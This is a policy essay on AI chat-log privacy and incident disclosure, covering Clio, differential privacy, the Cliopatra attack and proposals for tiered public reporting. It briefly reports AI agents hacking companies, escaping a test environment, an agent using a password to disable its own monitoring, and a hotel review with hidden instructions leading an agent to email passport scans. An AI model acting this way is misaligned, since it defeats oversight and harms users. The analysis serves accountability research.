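None of these experiments gives a re-identification rate for ordinary chatbot use. The interviews were unusually revealing because they asked people about their work. A single conversation about a broken dishwasher identifies nobody, though a year of one person's conversations might be closer to a Hacker News profile in how much it reveals. The stronger argument for caution is that a release is permanent and the risk of re-identification grows over time. Li noted that more of the scientists would become identifiable as their unpublished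 papers came out and as models improved.

### How Clio works

Clio is the system behind Anthropic's 2026 pilot, in which outside researchers received descriptions of groups of conversations. It has five main steps:

1. *Extracting features.* A small model answers questions about each conversation. Its instructions are to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns, and to answer open-ended questions in at most two sentences.
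2. *Clustering.* Software converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then puts conversations with similar lists into the same group.
3. *Summarising.* A larger model reads a sample of 50 answers from the group and 50 similar answers from outside it. It writes a short title and a two-sentence description, again with instructions to exclude private information.
4. *Minimum group sizes.* Clio sets a minimum for accounts as well as conversations, because one heavy user could otherwise fill a group alone.
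5. *Privacy audit.* A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.

One WildChat user asked how to make a father character in a modified version of Minecraft. In a demonstration, Clio placed the request in a group titled "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". The title protects the user well, but a reader could not work out the request from it.

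Tamkin and colleagues did not publish the minimum group sizes. They also withheld the number of groups, because abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. Anthropic tells users only that each finding must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how common a behaviour must be to appear in the results.

To test the system's privacy, Tamkin and colleagues had a model score text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, which they considered acceptable, meant that the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. The share of conversations scoring 1 or 2 fell from about 10% in the raw data to about 1.5% after the first step. Nearly all the final group descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

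Those results depend on the model that gave the scores. It was 98% accurate on 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained fictional private details that the researchers had inserted. This is good evidence that the model detects names, addresses and financial details, but weaker evidence that it detects combinations of ordinary facts, such as the professor's career, that only a determined searcher would connect to a person. Language models also wrote the descriptions that this model checked, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that failures at different stages might be correlated.

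Anthropic still uses the method, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. The 2026 pilot drew on conversations from April and May of that year and included only people on Anthropic's consumer plans, so the results do not cover companies that build products on Claude. The study published only aggregates, but the partners looked at WildChat, a public collection of conversations, before settling their questions. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final versions. Anthropic also commissioned an extra privacy audit because it hopes to expand the programme.

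Anthropic can see more than it publishes. When it runs the system to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. These investigations uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, in which no single conversation had broken the rules. Anthropic has a good reason to treat misuse investigations differently from public reporting, since it has to identify an account to ban it. But its staff may be able to see the small groups that the public results leave out.

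Aggregate data can still embarrass the company that publishes it. Tamkin and colleagues reported that Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are supposed to detect harmful conversations, flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. This figure helps anyone judging the company's safeguards, and it exposes no user.

### Whether group summaries leak

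A summary of a group of conversations can reveal one person's secret if it quotes that person. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested this by planting invented email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases in 3,000 synthetic conversations. Software sorted the conversations into 54 groups, 52 of which contained planted secrets. When the summaries quoted representative conversations, only 51 of the 1,835 planted secrets (2.8%) leaked, but they were spread across the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups.

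Mehta then required at least 25 conversations per group and used software to remove anything that looked like an identifier. No secrets leaked, but 22 of the 54 groups (41%) disappeared. The software had patterns for finding the planted secrets, which makes the result less impressive. Real users reveal themselves in less predictable ways, and Mehta acknowledged that this kind of redaction would miss a phrase like "the developer from Palo Alto" who posted about a startup on a particular date. Mehta also applied both protections together, so the effect of the minimum group size alone is unclear.

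*CanaryBench* is a poor guide to how often Clio leaks private details, since Clio's model is instructed to describe common themes and leave such details out. It is more useful for measuring how much detail a minimum group size removes. Mehta recommended larger minimums for sensitive subjects such as mental health, partly because people might stop asking for help if they feared appearing in published results. This precaution is reasonable, but it would remove the most detail from a subject where outsiders have particular reason to look for harm.

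In a harder test, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) simulated a deliberate attack on Clio in *Cliopatra*. They chose Clio because it was the only well-documented system of its kind that made strong privacy claims. They ran a local copy on a mixture of real WildChat conversations and invented medical ones. The simulated attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, with almost no false identifications. Fewer targets were vulnerable when the dataset was larger.

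Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether the attack was feasible. The auditors it hired for the 2026 pilot were "unable to reidentify any users or find any violation of our threat model". Annamalai and colleagues replied that the audit had not considered an outsider who both planted conversations and read the published results. The two findings are compatible because the audit and the attack tested different things. Neither shows that anyone has extracted a real user's secrets from Clio. The attack does show that a minimum group size protects people only if the other members of the group are genuine, and a provider cannot always tell whether they are.

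### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces the judgement that a summary looks safe with a mathematical limit. It applies to a procedure, *M*, that takes a dataset and produces a result for publication, with some deliberate randomness along the way. Let *x* and *x′* be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*:

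Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.5, the probability can change by a factor of at most *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, so a result with a 10% chance of appearing without somebody's record has at most about a 16.5% chance with it. A reader who sees the result learns little about whether the record was included. If ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the guarantee is much weaker. Delta (δ) is a small extra probability, typically one in a million, that allows for rare exceptions to this limit.

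The usual way to protect a simple count is to add random noise, typically of a size around 1/ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy but a less accurate count. Each further publication from the same data weakens the privacy protection, because the ε values add together.

The guarantee of differential privacy holds even against an attacker who knows everything about everyone else in the dataset, and it does not depend on a model obeying its instructions. Tamkin and colleagues thought the method would be difficult to apply to Clio because the system publishes written descriptions. Adding noise to a count is easy, but there is no obvious way to add it to a sentence.

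In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) at Google used a model to summarise each conversation, then a differentially private method to find the centres of groups of similar conversations. Their system adds noise to the size of each group and skips those that fall below a threshold. For the remaining groups, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. A final model writes each group's description using only the most common keywords. It has no access to the conversations, so it cannot repeat anything private from them.

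Urania loses a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran it on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics it recovered from those found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The table gives the result for each setting, where epsilon is the total for clustering, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Total epsilon | Share of topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 90.7% |
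| 17 | 72.3% |
| 14 | 46.1% |
| 8 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 under the weakest protection to 300 under the strongest. Even the strongest setting is fairly loose by the standard of the formula, since an epsilon of 5 allows one conversation to make a result about 148 times as likely. The guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so someone who had ten conversations would have much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues left protecting whole users to future work.

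Urania's descriptions were vaguer than the non-private system's. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the non-private system filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. Language models asked to compare the two systems' summaries rated Urania's better 62% to 70% of the time, but Liu and colleagues suspected that human readers would notice the lost detail. Some of Urania's groups may not describe anything real, because the system gives random keywords to any empty group that passes the size threshold because of the noise.

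Whether the extra protection is worth this drawback depends partly on how likely an attack is. In a simple test, Liu and colleagues tried to detect from the summaries whether one sensitive conversation was in the data. Guessing would score 0.5, and they scored 0.58 against the non-private system and 0.53 against Urania, suggesting that the non-private system leaked only a little. *Cliopatra* used a far more determined attacker and found a far larger leak. Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both papers, which argue for the same remedy.

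### A rare harm in a million conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives a particular kind of dangerous medical advice once in every 200,000 conversations, and its provider analyses a random sample of one million. The sample should contain about five cases, which we can assume come from five different people.

A minimum group size of 50, which Annamalai and colleagues mention as a possible value, would remove a group of five. In a system like Clio, the five conversations might never form a group. The software has to assign every conversation to a group, so it could easily place them among thousands of harmless questions about medicines, and the group's description would reflect the harmless majority. Tamkin and colleagues accepted that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, even when that behaviour has serious consequences.

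A harm that occurs once in 200,000 conversations would appear only about once in each of the 250,000-conversation samples from Anthropic's 2026 pilot. A larger sample would help, because the provider could expect 50 cases in ten million conversations, although those cases would still need to end up in the same group.

Differential privacy would probably hide the five cases as well. If the system discovers its categories from the data, the mere appearance of an unusual category could reveal that a particular person was in the dataset. The system therefore publishes a category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold. The usual threshold is chosen so that a category with a single member has a probability of δ of being published. If each person contributes to only one category, it is:

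1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

With an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of one in a million, the threshold is 1 + 13.12/0.5, or about 27. For a true count of five to pass, the noise would have to add more than 22, which happens about once in 135,000 times. Urania uses a slightly different formula to select keywords, which would give a threshold of 25 with these values and lead to the same outcome.

If the provider chose a weaker guarantee, with an epsilon of 4, the threshold would fall to about 4.3 and the five cases would usually appear. But one person's record could make a result 55 times as likely, compared with 1.65 times before. People who had received dangerous medical advice might reasonably object, since they would be among the easiest to recognise.

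### Counting harms chosen in advance

The provider could instead decide what to count before looking at the data. It could draw up a list of harms, including this kind of medical advice, and publish a count for each one, even when the count is zero. A category's presence on the list would then reveal nothing about anyone, so the provider would not need a threshold and would only have to add noise to each count.

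With an epsilon of 0.5, the noise would change the count by about two on average and by less than six 95% of the time. A true count of five might therefore appear as three or eight, and the published count could not distinguish five cases from none with much confidence. But the noise does not grow with the sample, so in ten million conversations, where the provider would expect about 50 cases, it would usually publish a number between 44 and 56.

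A provider that preferred minimum group sizes could still report that a harm on its list appeared in fewer than 50 of the million conversations. Readers would then know that it occurred in fewer than one in 20,000. So privacy is a weak reason for refusing to publish the frequency of a known harm, even a rare one.

Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than privacy. Somebody has to define the harm and build a classifier that recognises it. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms in the sample of one million, alongside the five real cases. Staff could read the flagged conversations and correct the count before publication, but outsiders would have to trust the corrections.

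Unexpected harms are harder to handle because nobody can list them in advance. A list of likely failures would probably have omitted the stray Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's English answers in 2025. Anthropic designed Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for, but the company can publish a pattern only when it affects enough people.

Even an accurate count leaves out most of what an investigator would want to know. If a provider reported five cases of dangerous medical advice, readers could not tell whether the chatbot gave the advice unprompted or the users pressed for it after several refusals. Nor would they know whether all five users asked about the same drug, or whether the chatbot told any of them to see a doctor. Those details determine how to fix the problem and how far the company is to blame. To find them, someone has to read the conversations, or at least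 query them in detail through a secure system.

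## The case for public disclosure

An accurate count of harms or a full transcript of a harmful incident can help hold a company accountable only if it reaches someone who can use it. Advocates of public disclosure argue that regulators should not be the only outsiders with that information.

### Why regulators may not be enough

Accountability requires an audience, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist, which Mark Bovens called a forum in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). To hold an AI company to account, the forum must know what happened and be able to check the company's version and act on what it finds. Openness alone is not enough, because nobody may examine what a company publishes. A purely voluntary account also falls short, since Bovens required those giving the account to feel obliged to do so.

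A regulator can meet all these conditions without the public seeing anything. It may also be able to demand documents and impose fines, which the public cannot do. But it may lack the staff to study the reports it receives, the legal power to act on them, or the will to confront a large company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, warns that reports held by a state agency with limited authority would bring the drawbacks of reporting without most of the benefits. Publication also lets people judge the regulator, which surgeons and patients could not do while the FDA kept its surgical stapler reports in a closed database.

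Members of the public have their own powers. Customers can leave, injured people can sue, and voters can press for new laws. Bovens noted that those who hold others to account need not impose the consequences themselves. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to demand a remedy. Journalists often work the same way. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. GovAI observed that the public had learned of the year's incidents from AI companies, the firms their agents breached, independent researchers and government evaluators. It saw this as a sign of gaps in mandatory reporting.

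Companies already disclose some AI risks to investors, but they select the ones that could affect their finances. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. For half of the incidents, the company mentioned no risk of that type either beforehand or in its next filing. The filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had not listed this type of harm. Lawsuits are unlikely to bring such harms to light either, because harms that are spread across a whole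 society rarely give any one person grounds to sue.

### Four benefits of publication

Publication can warn people who are still at risk. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects deepfakes, drew a comparison with data breaches in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). When companies do not have to announce a breach, customers may find out only after their information appears on the dark web, although the hackers already knew. A useful warning identifies the product, the version and the dates, and describes what users should look for. It does not need the victim's name, and seldom needs the exact method of an attack. A total number of incidents would not serve this purpose, because a hospital that learned only that AI medical tools had failed ten times would not know whether to switch off its own.

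Independent verification requires much more detail. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors discussed the public facts online. Arnold and Llerena called outside experts "invaluable" in analysing the breach, and expected further investigation to go substantially better because the discussion had happened in public. They credited Stephen Casper with several of the most important questions: how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the prompts and incentives pushed the models towards breaking the rules, and how the models' safeguards differed from those of public models. The answers would help show whether OpenAI had simply built a weak test environment or whether released models might behave the same way.

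OpenAI had published only a summary at that stage, so the outsiders did more to improve the questions than to answer them. To check the company's account, they would have needed a timeline, the test's configuration and preferably the agents' logs, but not the names of individual employees. To check a usage statistic, outsiders need a definition of what the company counted, an explanation of how it chose the sample, and a way to test its classifier on real conversations.

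A figure has to be about a specific company to put pressure on it. Allmendinger and colleagues cited two precedents. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and AI providers narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made them public. Neither required publishing details about individuals. An industry-wide total would probably have had less effect, since each company could have blamed its rivals. Such a total can also be unfair to careful companies. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, even the most responsible company gets blamed for harm caused by the least responsible.

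There is still little evidence that disclosure changes how AI companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues described several companies that acted after an incident, including Snap, which added safeguards to its chatbot. The researchers attributed these changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to anything in the companies' securities filings. Publication may therefore work mainly by giving those groups something to act on.

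Aggregate figures can be very useful to lawmakers. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-rights non-profit in Washington, argues that policymakers need to know how common different harms are before they can decide which deserve attention. In 2024, soon after researchers found that leading chatbots often gave wrong information about American elections, Google stopped Gemini from answering election questions. People outside Google could not tell whether this did more good than harm, because they did not know how many users had been asking about elections or what those users wanted to know.

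Totals are less helpful when lawmakers want to know why systems fail. Hoefer (2026) argued in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a collection of reports would show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Insurers could learn which controls reduce risk, and courts could distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. These uses require descriptions of causes, but often not the company's name. Hoefer was writing about reports to federal agencies, so lawmakers might get this benefit from a confidential system. Insurers and independent evaluators would still need access to the reports or a published version.

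### Proposals for usage reports

Social media companies regularly publish figures on the harmful content they find. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called on generative AI companies to do the same. For each kind of harmful output, a company would have to:

- define the harm and explain how it detects it;
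- report how often it occurred during the period;
- describe how it enforces its terms of service, if the output violated them, and analyse how well this works;
- describe its other safeguards, such as filters, and analyse how well they work.

The reports would cover people who use AI to harm others, people who rely on wrong answers about medicine, law or money, and harmful output that nobody requested. For example, Lensa, an app that makes avatars, sometimes returned sexualised images when women uploaded selfies.

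Narayanan and Kapoor thought the reports feasible because a company would need to examine only a sample of conversations. A random sample of 100,000 should contain about 100 cases of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. If reviewers classify the conversations correctly, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, however many conversations the service handles. Software could pick out the conversations about medicine, and a doctor would judge whether the chatbot's advice was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor considered the expense of hiring such experts justified because AI companies push many of their costs onto others.

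Nicholas called the lack of such data the "use case information gap". Researchers could test whether a chatbot would give bad advice, but not find out how many people had received it. Nicholas was particularly worried about unexpected harms. When children started eating laundry detergent pods, people could see it on social media and health officials could respond, but a chatbot could recommend something equally dangerous in private. Nicholas proposed tools that let users donate their conversations to researchers, transparency reports from companies, and direct access to logs with privacy protections.

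Nicholas wanted the reports to include companies' answers to questions from outside experts, as well as patterns the companies had found themselves. If news broke that somebody had fallen seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice, health officials could ask how many people had used it to diagnose the same disease. Officials would need to interpret the answer carefully, because some of those people might be testing the chatbot after seeing the news. Nicholas also warned that the reports could turn into marketing if companies had broad control over what went into them.

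In August 2024, Nicholas knew of no major AI company that had shared chat logs with outside researchers or published meaningful usage patterns. Anthropic described Clio later that year, and in 2026 it analysed conversations on behalf of outside researchers, a form of access that Nicholas had suggested. In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among ChatGPT users. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at the company, objected in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprinted *New York Times* essay, that OpenAI had given no earlier figures for comparison. Adler wanted regular reports, perhaps quarterly. Georgetown Law (2025) published a similar criticism of occasional snapshots based on measures that the company had selected. Both wanted a consistent series, which the public would need to tell whether the safeguards were working.

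Even after these publications, the industry disclosed little about usage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and usage data and the effects of models after release were among the least disclosed topics. The two averages are not strictly comparable because the 2025 index changed many of the indicators and added new companies, but most companies that appeared in both years also lost points. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspected that large companies wanted to avoid an embarrassing rank but had little incentive to aim for a high one.

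The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, argued in August 2026 that even regular, well-designed statistics would not serve clinicians who study how chatbots affect people over time. For example, a finding that 1% of conversations mentioned loneliness in both January and June would not show whether different people mentioned it each month or the same people were growing steadily more dependent on the chatbot. Clinicians need transcripts that follow one anonymised user across many sessions, because a dangerous pattern can take months to emerge, as court filings about the death of the teenager Adam Raine describe. They would also like to know whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, and to link the transcripts to information such as health or loneliness scores.

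A few researchers get data through partnerships with AI companies, which the Center considered a poor substitute. These researchers need contacts inside the company, must trust that the data is complete, and may hesitate to publish unflattering results. But linked transcripts are among the easiest records to trace to a person, and the Center did not propose releasing them to everyone. Its models include UK Biobank, which lets approved researchers study the health of half a million volunteers, and the FDA's Sentinel System, which answers researchers' queries while hospitals and insurers keep the underlying records. Clinicians' needs are therefore a good argument against relying on aggregates, but a weak one for full public disclosure.

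### Objections to disclosure

The risk of helping attackers is a reason to delay or omit technical details, but seldom a reason to hide that an incident occurred. Under the reporting framework it adopted in September 2026, OpenAI may issue an early notice and hold back the details for security or legal reasons. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, take longer. Arnold and Llerena proposed a similar approach for laws, in which a company would send a simple notice when rapid reporting would interfere with repairs, then explain the incident fully later. If a weakness cannot be fixed, a company might have to withhold the method indefinitely, but it could still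 publish the date, the product and the harm.

Competitors could also exploit some kinds of data. Nicholas described how researchers at Berkeley spent only $300 training a model on about 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, and it reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance. That is a serious objection to publishing conversations in bulk, but a competitor could not train a model on a table of error rates. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that usage statistics might help rivals build products, and replied that consumers would benefit from more competition.

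Raw counts of incidents can mislead even when each entry is accurate. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) counted 362 reported AI incidents in 2025, a record. Allmendinger and colleagues identified 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, but would have had only 2,872 without the OECD's monitor. They warned that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It is also hard to judge risk from counts without a measure of use. McGregor pointed out that the public trusts aviation because the government knows how safe flying is per mile. This is a reason to publish usage figures alongside incident counts.

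Arnold and Llerena acknowledged that companies that disclose voluntarily attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. Even under a mandate, the companies that monitor most closely would tend to report the most incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that companies explain how they detect each harm would help readers take this into account. Disclosure may also benefit companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cited research that found stock prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk.

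Lawsuits are a harder problem because, as Hoefer noted, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, took the opposite view. She told Bloomberg Government that a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on the lessons would have evidence that it had behaved reasonably. That may help careful companies, but it would do little for one whose report shows that it ignored a warning. If fear of lawsuits or publicity makes people less candid, as defenders of confidentiality argue, delaying publication would not solve the problem. That would be a reason not to publish any account that identifies the company, though broad totals could still be safe.

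Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that disclosure rules are well intended but can backfire and "not produce information that's all that useful". He said sweeping requirements would burden developers and collect unnecessary information. If every mandate had these faults, there would be little point in requiring publication.

The SEC filings provide some support for this view. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, but many of the disclosures are generic. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 845 incidents where the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after the incident. In 45% of cases the company left the relevant passage unchanged, and in another 44% it reworded the passage without adding anything about the risk. Cybersecurity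 disclosures have had a similar problem. They were once associated with later breaches, but the link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed.

Those filings cover what might go wrong, which lawyers can describe in general terms. The mine operators had to report what had already happened, which is harder to reduce to standard phrases. Thierer's objection is therefore much stronger against vague duties to describe risks than against duties to count specified events or explain a particular failure.

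Thierer preferred a narrower mandate, limited to critical incidents involving specific capabilities. A narrow rule produces less paperwork but can miss important events. Arnold and Llerena, for example, doubted that existing state laws covered even the Hugging Face breach. They suggested requiring brief reports on a wide range of events and more burdensome disclosures only for a narrower class.

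## The case for giving different audiences different levels of detail

A law can match the amount of detail to the seriousness of an event by requiring brief reports on many events and full reports on a few. Tiered disclosure also matches detail to the reader, giving each audience the information it can use, when it needs it. If an AI agent leaks a patient's records, the patient needs to know quickly which ones, but has no use for the agent's logs. An engineer studying the leak needs the logs, but can wait a month for them and does not need the patient's name. On this view, people do not have to choose between secrecy and full publication if different audiences can read different documents.

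### Confidential reports and public lessons

In CircleID, Accascina proposed a default for SAFE, the planned exchange for AI incidents: "reports confidential, lessons public". A confidential report might record that an engineer at a named company gave an agent an administrator's password to save time. The public lesson would be that the agent used the password to switch off its own monitoring, and that other companies should restrict what their agents can reach.

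Exceptions to publishing the lesson would have to be "narrow, documented, reviewable and time-limited". Accascina did not define these conditions, but their meaning is fairly clear. A narrow exception would hold back one dangerous detail, such as the wording of an attack, and leave the rest. Readers would know from the documentation that something was missing and why. Somebody outside the company could review the decision, and the exception would lapse after a set time.

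The company could correct errors and point out concrete risks, but would not be the sole judge of whether publication was safe. Accascina feared that harm to a company's reputation might otherwise start to count as a danger to the public. Keeping lessons within a closed network could also hurt its members, who might suffer the consequences if outside developers repeated mistakes that the members already understood.

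This rule serves learning better than accountability. Other developers can use a lesson without the company's name to avoid a failure, but customers and legislators can't use it to find out who was responsible. It also matters who writes the lesson. NASA has no stake in the pilots' reports it edits, but a company describing its own failure has a reason to present it as bad luck.

### A short notice followed by a full report

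Arnold and Llerena were more concerned with timing. They proposed a simple early notice, with a full report required once the company had resolved the incident, or earlier if officials asked. If officials couldn't ask for it earlier, a company could postpone the full report by insisting that the incident was still unresolved.

Their questions about the break-in at Hugging Face show why one report is seldom enough. Besides Casper's questions about the test, they asked how OpenAI had detected the breach, how long that took, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it told the affected parties. They also asked whether any harm was continuing and what safeguards OpenAI would add before it resumed testing. An early notice can warn people, but a company can answer few of these questions on the first day, so people need a later report to judge the company.

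Officials may not know which details they need until after a serious event, so Arnold and Llerena wanted them to have the power to investigate. They also wanted governments to pass the information to whoever could act on it, including legislators, federal agencies and close allies. For some reports, they would let companies remove names or combine several events, so a company would not suffer for finding its own problems.

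### Categories in place of narratives

Pustozerova and colleagues proposed varying a report's detail depending on whether it was for the public, for engineers trying to reproduce the incident, or for a court. A company would keep far more evidence than it disclosed to any of them. They suggested replacing narratives with categories, which would resemble those of VERIS, an existing framework for recording security incidents.

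A narrative report might describe how a travel agency's AI booking agent read a hotel review containing hidden instructions and emailed customers' passport scans to an attacker. A categorical report would record only that the attack came through outside data, the agent used email, personal data leaked and no human approved the action. The categorical report would be much harder to trace to the agency. It would also be easier to compare with other reports, because every company would choose from the same answers.

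The difficulty is deciding how fine to make the categories. A form with five questions and four possible answers to each allows 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. If companies filed 300 reports a year, most combinations would be empty and many of the others would contain a single report, which a competitor might recognise. A form with only two such questions would have 16 combinations, averaging about 19 reports each, but it might not distinguish a hidden instruction from a stolen password.

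Pustozerova and colleagues warned that rare combinations could either identify somebody or disappear when the publisher added noise or removed small groups. New kinds of failure are rare at first, so these methods would tend to hide the incidents other developers could learn most from. Publishing the answers to each question separately would avoid many of the small groups. But if 60 incidents involved email and 80 lacked human approval, readers could not tell how many involved both.

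### Queries that leave the data in place

Usage data presents a similar problem, and American drug regulation has a partial solution. In 2007, Congress required the FDA to monitor the safety of medical products actively instead of just waiting for reports. The resulting Sentinel System, which became fully operational in 2016, draws on records held by insurers and healthcare organisations. According to the Sentinel Initiative, these organisations are adding new data on 138.7 million people.

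The Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes how each organisation converts its records into a shared format and removes or masks details that directly identify patients. The organisation then runs a program that checks for missing values and contradictions, and Sentinel's staff compare the results with earlier data and ask about anything odd. When the FDA has a question, the staff send the same analysis program to every participating organisation. Each one runs the program on its own computers and normally returns only totals, which the staff combine for the FDA. If a question requires information about individuals, the organisation can send it without direct identifiers.

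The FDA can use Sentinel to estimate how common a problem is after a single case is reported. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) describes a published case of an infant who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to study how children used beta blockers and how often they had low blood sugar. Partly because of the results, it approved new warnings on the drugs' labels.

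The system can also look for harms that nobody has listed in advance, which is difficult with the usage summaries AI companies publish. Its software searches many diagnoses for any that are unusually common after people start taking a drug. In a test on erenumab, a migraine drug, it flagged a group of disorders affecting blood vessels in the brain. Reviewers needed to examine individual patients' histories only after the totals showed this pattern, and they found little reason to suspect the drug.

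Even so, between 2022 and 2024 the FDA judged Sentinel's main query system insufficient to study 134 safety concerns, all but nine of them identified before the product's approval. One common limitation is that insurance claims lack clinical detail. Chat logs would also have gaps. Nicholas gave the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an overdue payment. The user might be a fraudster or someone who dislikes asking a colleague for money, and the conversation might not reveal which.

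The public can see the results of Sentinel's analyses but has little say in which questions it studies. Its operators posted 221 analyses from 2022 to 2024, and they publish the code for studies that compare risks so that other researchers can repeat the work on their own data. But the Sentinel Initiative's *Sentinel System Principles and Policies* (2019) gives the FDA control of priorities and the final decision. Companies, universities and non-profits can submit questions through a separate programme, but the Sentinel Initiative has no mechanism for research collaborations proposed by independent investigators.

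The insurers and hospitals that hold Sentinel's data and run its queries did not make the drugs, but an AI company would be running queries about its own product. The Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* states that these organisations are usually not identified to the FDA. That makes sense when the question concerns a drug they all cover, but an AI regulator would often need to know whose chatbot had caused the harm. It would also need a way to check that the company had run the program unaltered on a fair sample.

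Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the closest equivalent in AI, a pilot in which the company ran the data collection for outside groups' studies. Anthropic could review the research only for users' privacy, information that could help people misuse Claude, the company's confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic, but they had no access to the conversations and so could not check whether Claude had classified those conversations correctly.

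A company may hesitate to open its data in this way if its competitors do not. The Center for Humane Technology therefore wants AI companies to build a shared system that would let researchers put the same question to all of them. Researchers could then compare companies much more easily, provided the companies defined and counted things the same way.

### Archives, clean rooms and donated conversations

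Some questions require access to the conversations themselves. A controlled-access archive holds individual records and lets approved researchers study them under agreed conditions. The Center's examples include the European Genome-phenome Archive, which stores genetic and clinical data from thousands of studies and releases it only under strict consent terms. An archive of chatbot conversations could let researchers follow one user over several months, or check another team's results by repeating its analysis.

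A data clean room is a secure computing environment where researchers can analyse sensitive records without taking copies away. Somebody typically checks the results before researchers can take them out. Researchers could read a sample of conversations there and work out how often the company's software had mislabelled them. Nicholas saw clean rooms as one way to provide access to chat logs, but cautioned that technical protections might not reduce the privacy risks enough to justify that access.

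Users can also donate their conversations, which makes researchers less dependent on AI companies. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their ChatGPT histories, then gave them to researchers and answered a survey. The conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in two other collections, and covered longer periods, which made them better suited to studying how a person's use changes. Donations can also reveal how safeguards perform in practice. Nicholas cited an analysis of WildChat in which publicly available prompts for getting around the safeguards worked 70% of the time.

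*Beyond Red Teaming*, a Tech Policy Press article by researchers at New York University, urged AI companies to make it easier for users to donate their data. Otherwise, researchers may have to build browser extensions that copy what appears on a user's screen. These require skill to build, barely work on phones and can attract legal threats. A simpler process would also bring in a wider range of donors. But if researchers rely on a company's tool, the company can restrict what it provides. Nicholas gave the example of a tool that lets users share their prompts but not the model's replies.

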